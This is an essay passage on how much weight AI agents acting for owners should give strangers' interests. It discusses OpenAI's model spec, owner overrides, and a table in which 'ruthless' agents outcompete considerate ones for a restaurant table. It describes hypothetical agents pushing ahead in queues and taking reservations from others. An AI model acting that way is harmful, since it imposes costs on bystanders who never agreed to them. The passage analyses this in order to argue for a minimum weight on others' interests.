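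Owners will also want to change how much weight the agent gives other people. O'Keefe and colleagues describe one approach, value alignment, in which the agent has moral limits that its owner can't override. OpenAI has recently moved in the other direction on one rule, controlling side effects. Only OpenAI could change that rule before, but users can now explicitly override it, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version of the spec also has clearer guidance on when the model needs authorisation.

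This is reasonable if the side effect is a deleted file on the owner's computer. It would be much less reasonable if a stranger lost a reservation, because that isn't the owner's to give up. OpenAI's firm safety boundaries still apply, but they may not cover a harm as minor as losing a place in a gym class.

As a compromise, makers could let owners raise the weight but not lower it below a minimum, such as 0.2. Owners wouldn't need an exception for emergencies, because urgency already raises *b*. If Harriet's child needs medicine quickly, saving 12 minutes may be worth several hours of other people's ordinary waiting. But Robbie usually has only Harriet's word that a trip is urgent. If she says every trip is, he will push in almost every time, even though his weight hasn't changed. Sending Robbie also lets her avoid lying in front of the people she is delaying.

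### Would people choose a considerate agent?

An owner may find it hard to trust an agent that also cares about her rivals. If Robbie comes back without a restaurant reservation, Harriet can't tell whether he failed to get one or let someone else have it. He could tell her whenever he held back and explain why, much as OpenAI wants its models to admit that they couldn't get the airline fee cancelled. Some owners would accept this, but others would look for a less considerate agent.

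The earlier contest, in which ten agents compete for a $100 table, shows how tempting it would be to switch. If an agent with a *w* of 0.5 gets the table for its owner, somebody else loses it. The agent subtracts half of that loss from its owner's gain, so it competes as if the table were worth only $50. The numbers below show each owner's average gain after paying for the agent's requests to the booking site.

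| Considerate agents (*w* = 0.5) | Ruthless agents (*w* = 0) | Gain per considerate agent's owner | Gain per ruthless agent's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | $5.50 | n/a |
| 9 | 1 | $2.77 | $27.70 |
| 8 | 2 | $0 | $25 |
| 0 | 10 | n/a | $1 |

If everyone has a considerate agent, the first owner to switch to a ruthless one gains about five times as much as before. Once two owners have switched, the other eight agents stop trying to win the table because winning would cost more than they think it is worth, so their owners have a reason to switch too. When everyone has switched, each owner gains only $1, less than any of them gained at the start.

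Ruthless agents wouldn't necessarily displace considerate ones everywhere. A booking site could admit only agents that limit their requests, and a maker may want to avoid a reputation for rudeness. Ruthlessness is also less tempting for tasks in which agents don't compete for a single prize. But if only one maker has its agents give a high weight to other people's interests, it will probably lose some customers to makers that don't.

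Owners might still support a minimum weight on other people's interests for everybody's agents, for purely selfish reasons. Suppose seven shoppers regularly meet at the same checkout, and each of their robots pushes ahead of the other six once with a full trolley. Each owner saves 12 minutes when her own robot pushes in and loses 60 when the others do. A minimum weight of 0.2 would stop all seven robots and save each owner a net 48 minutes.
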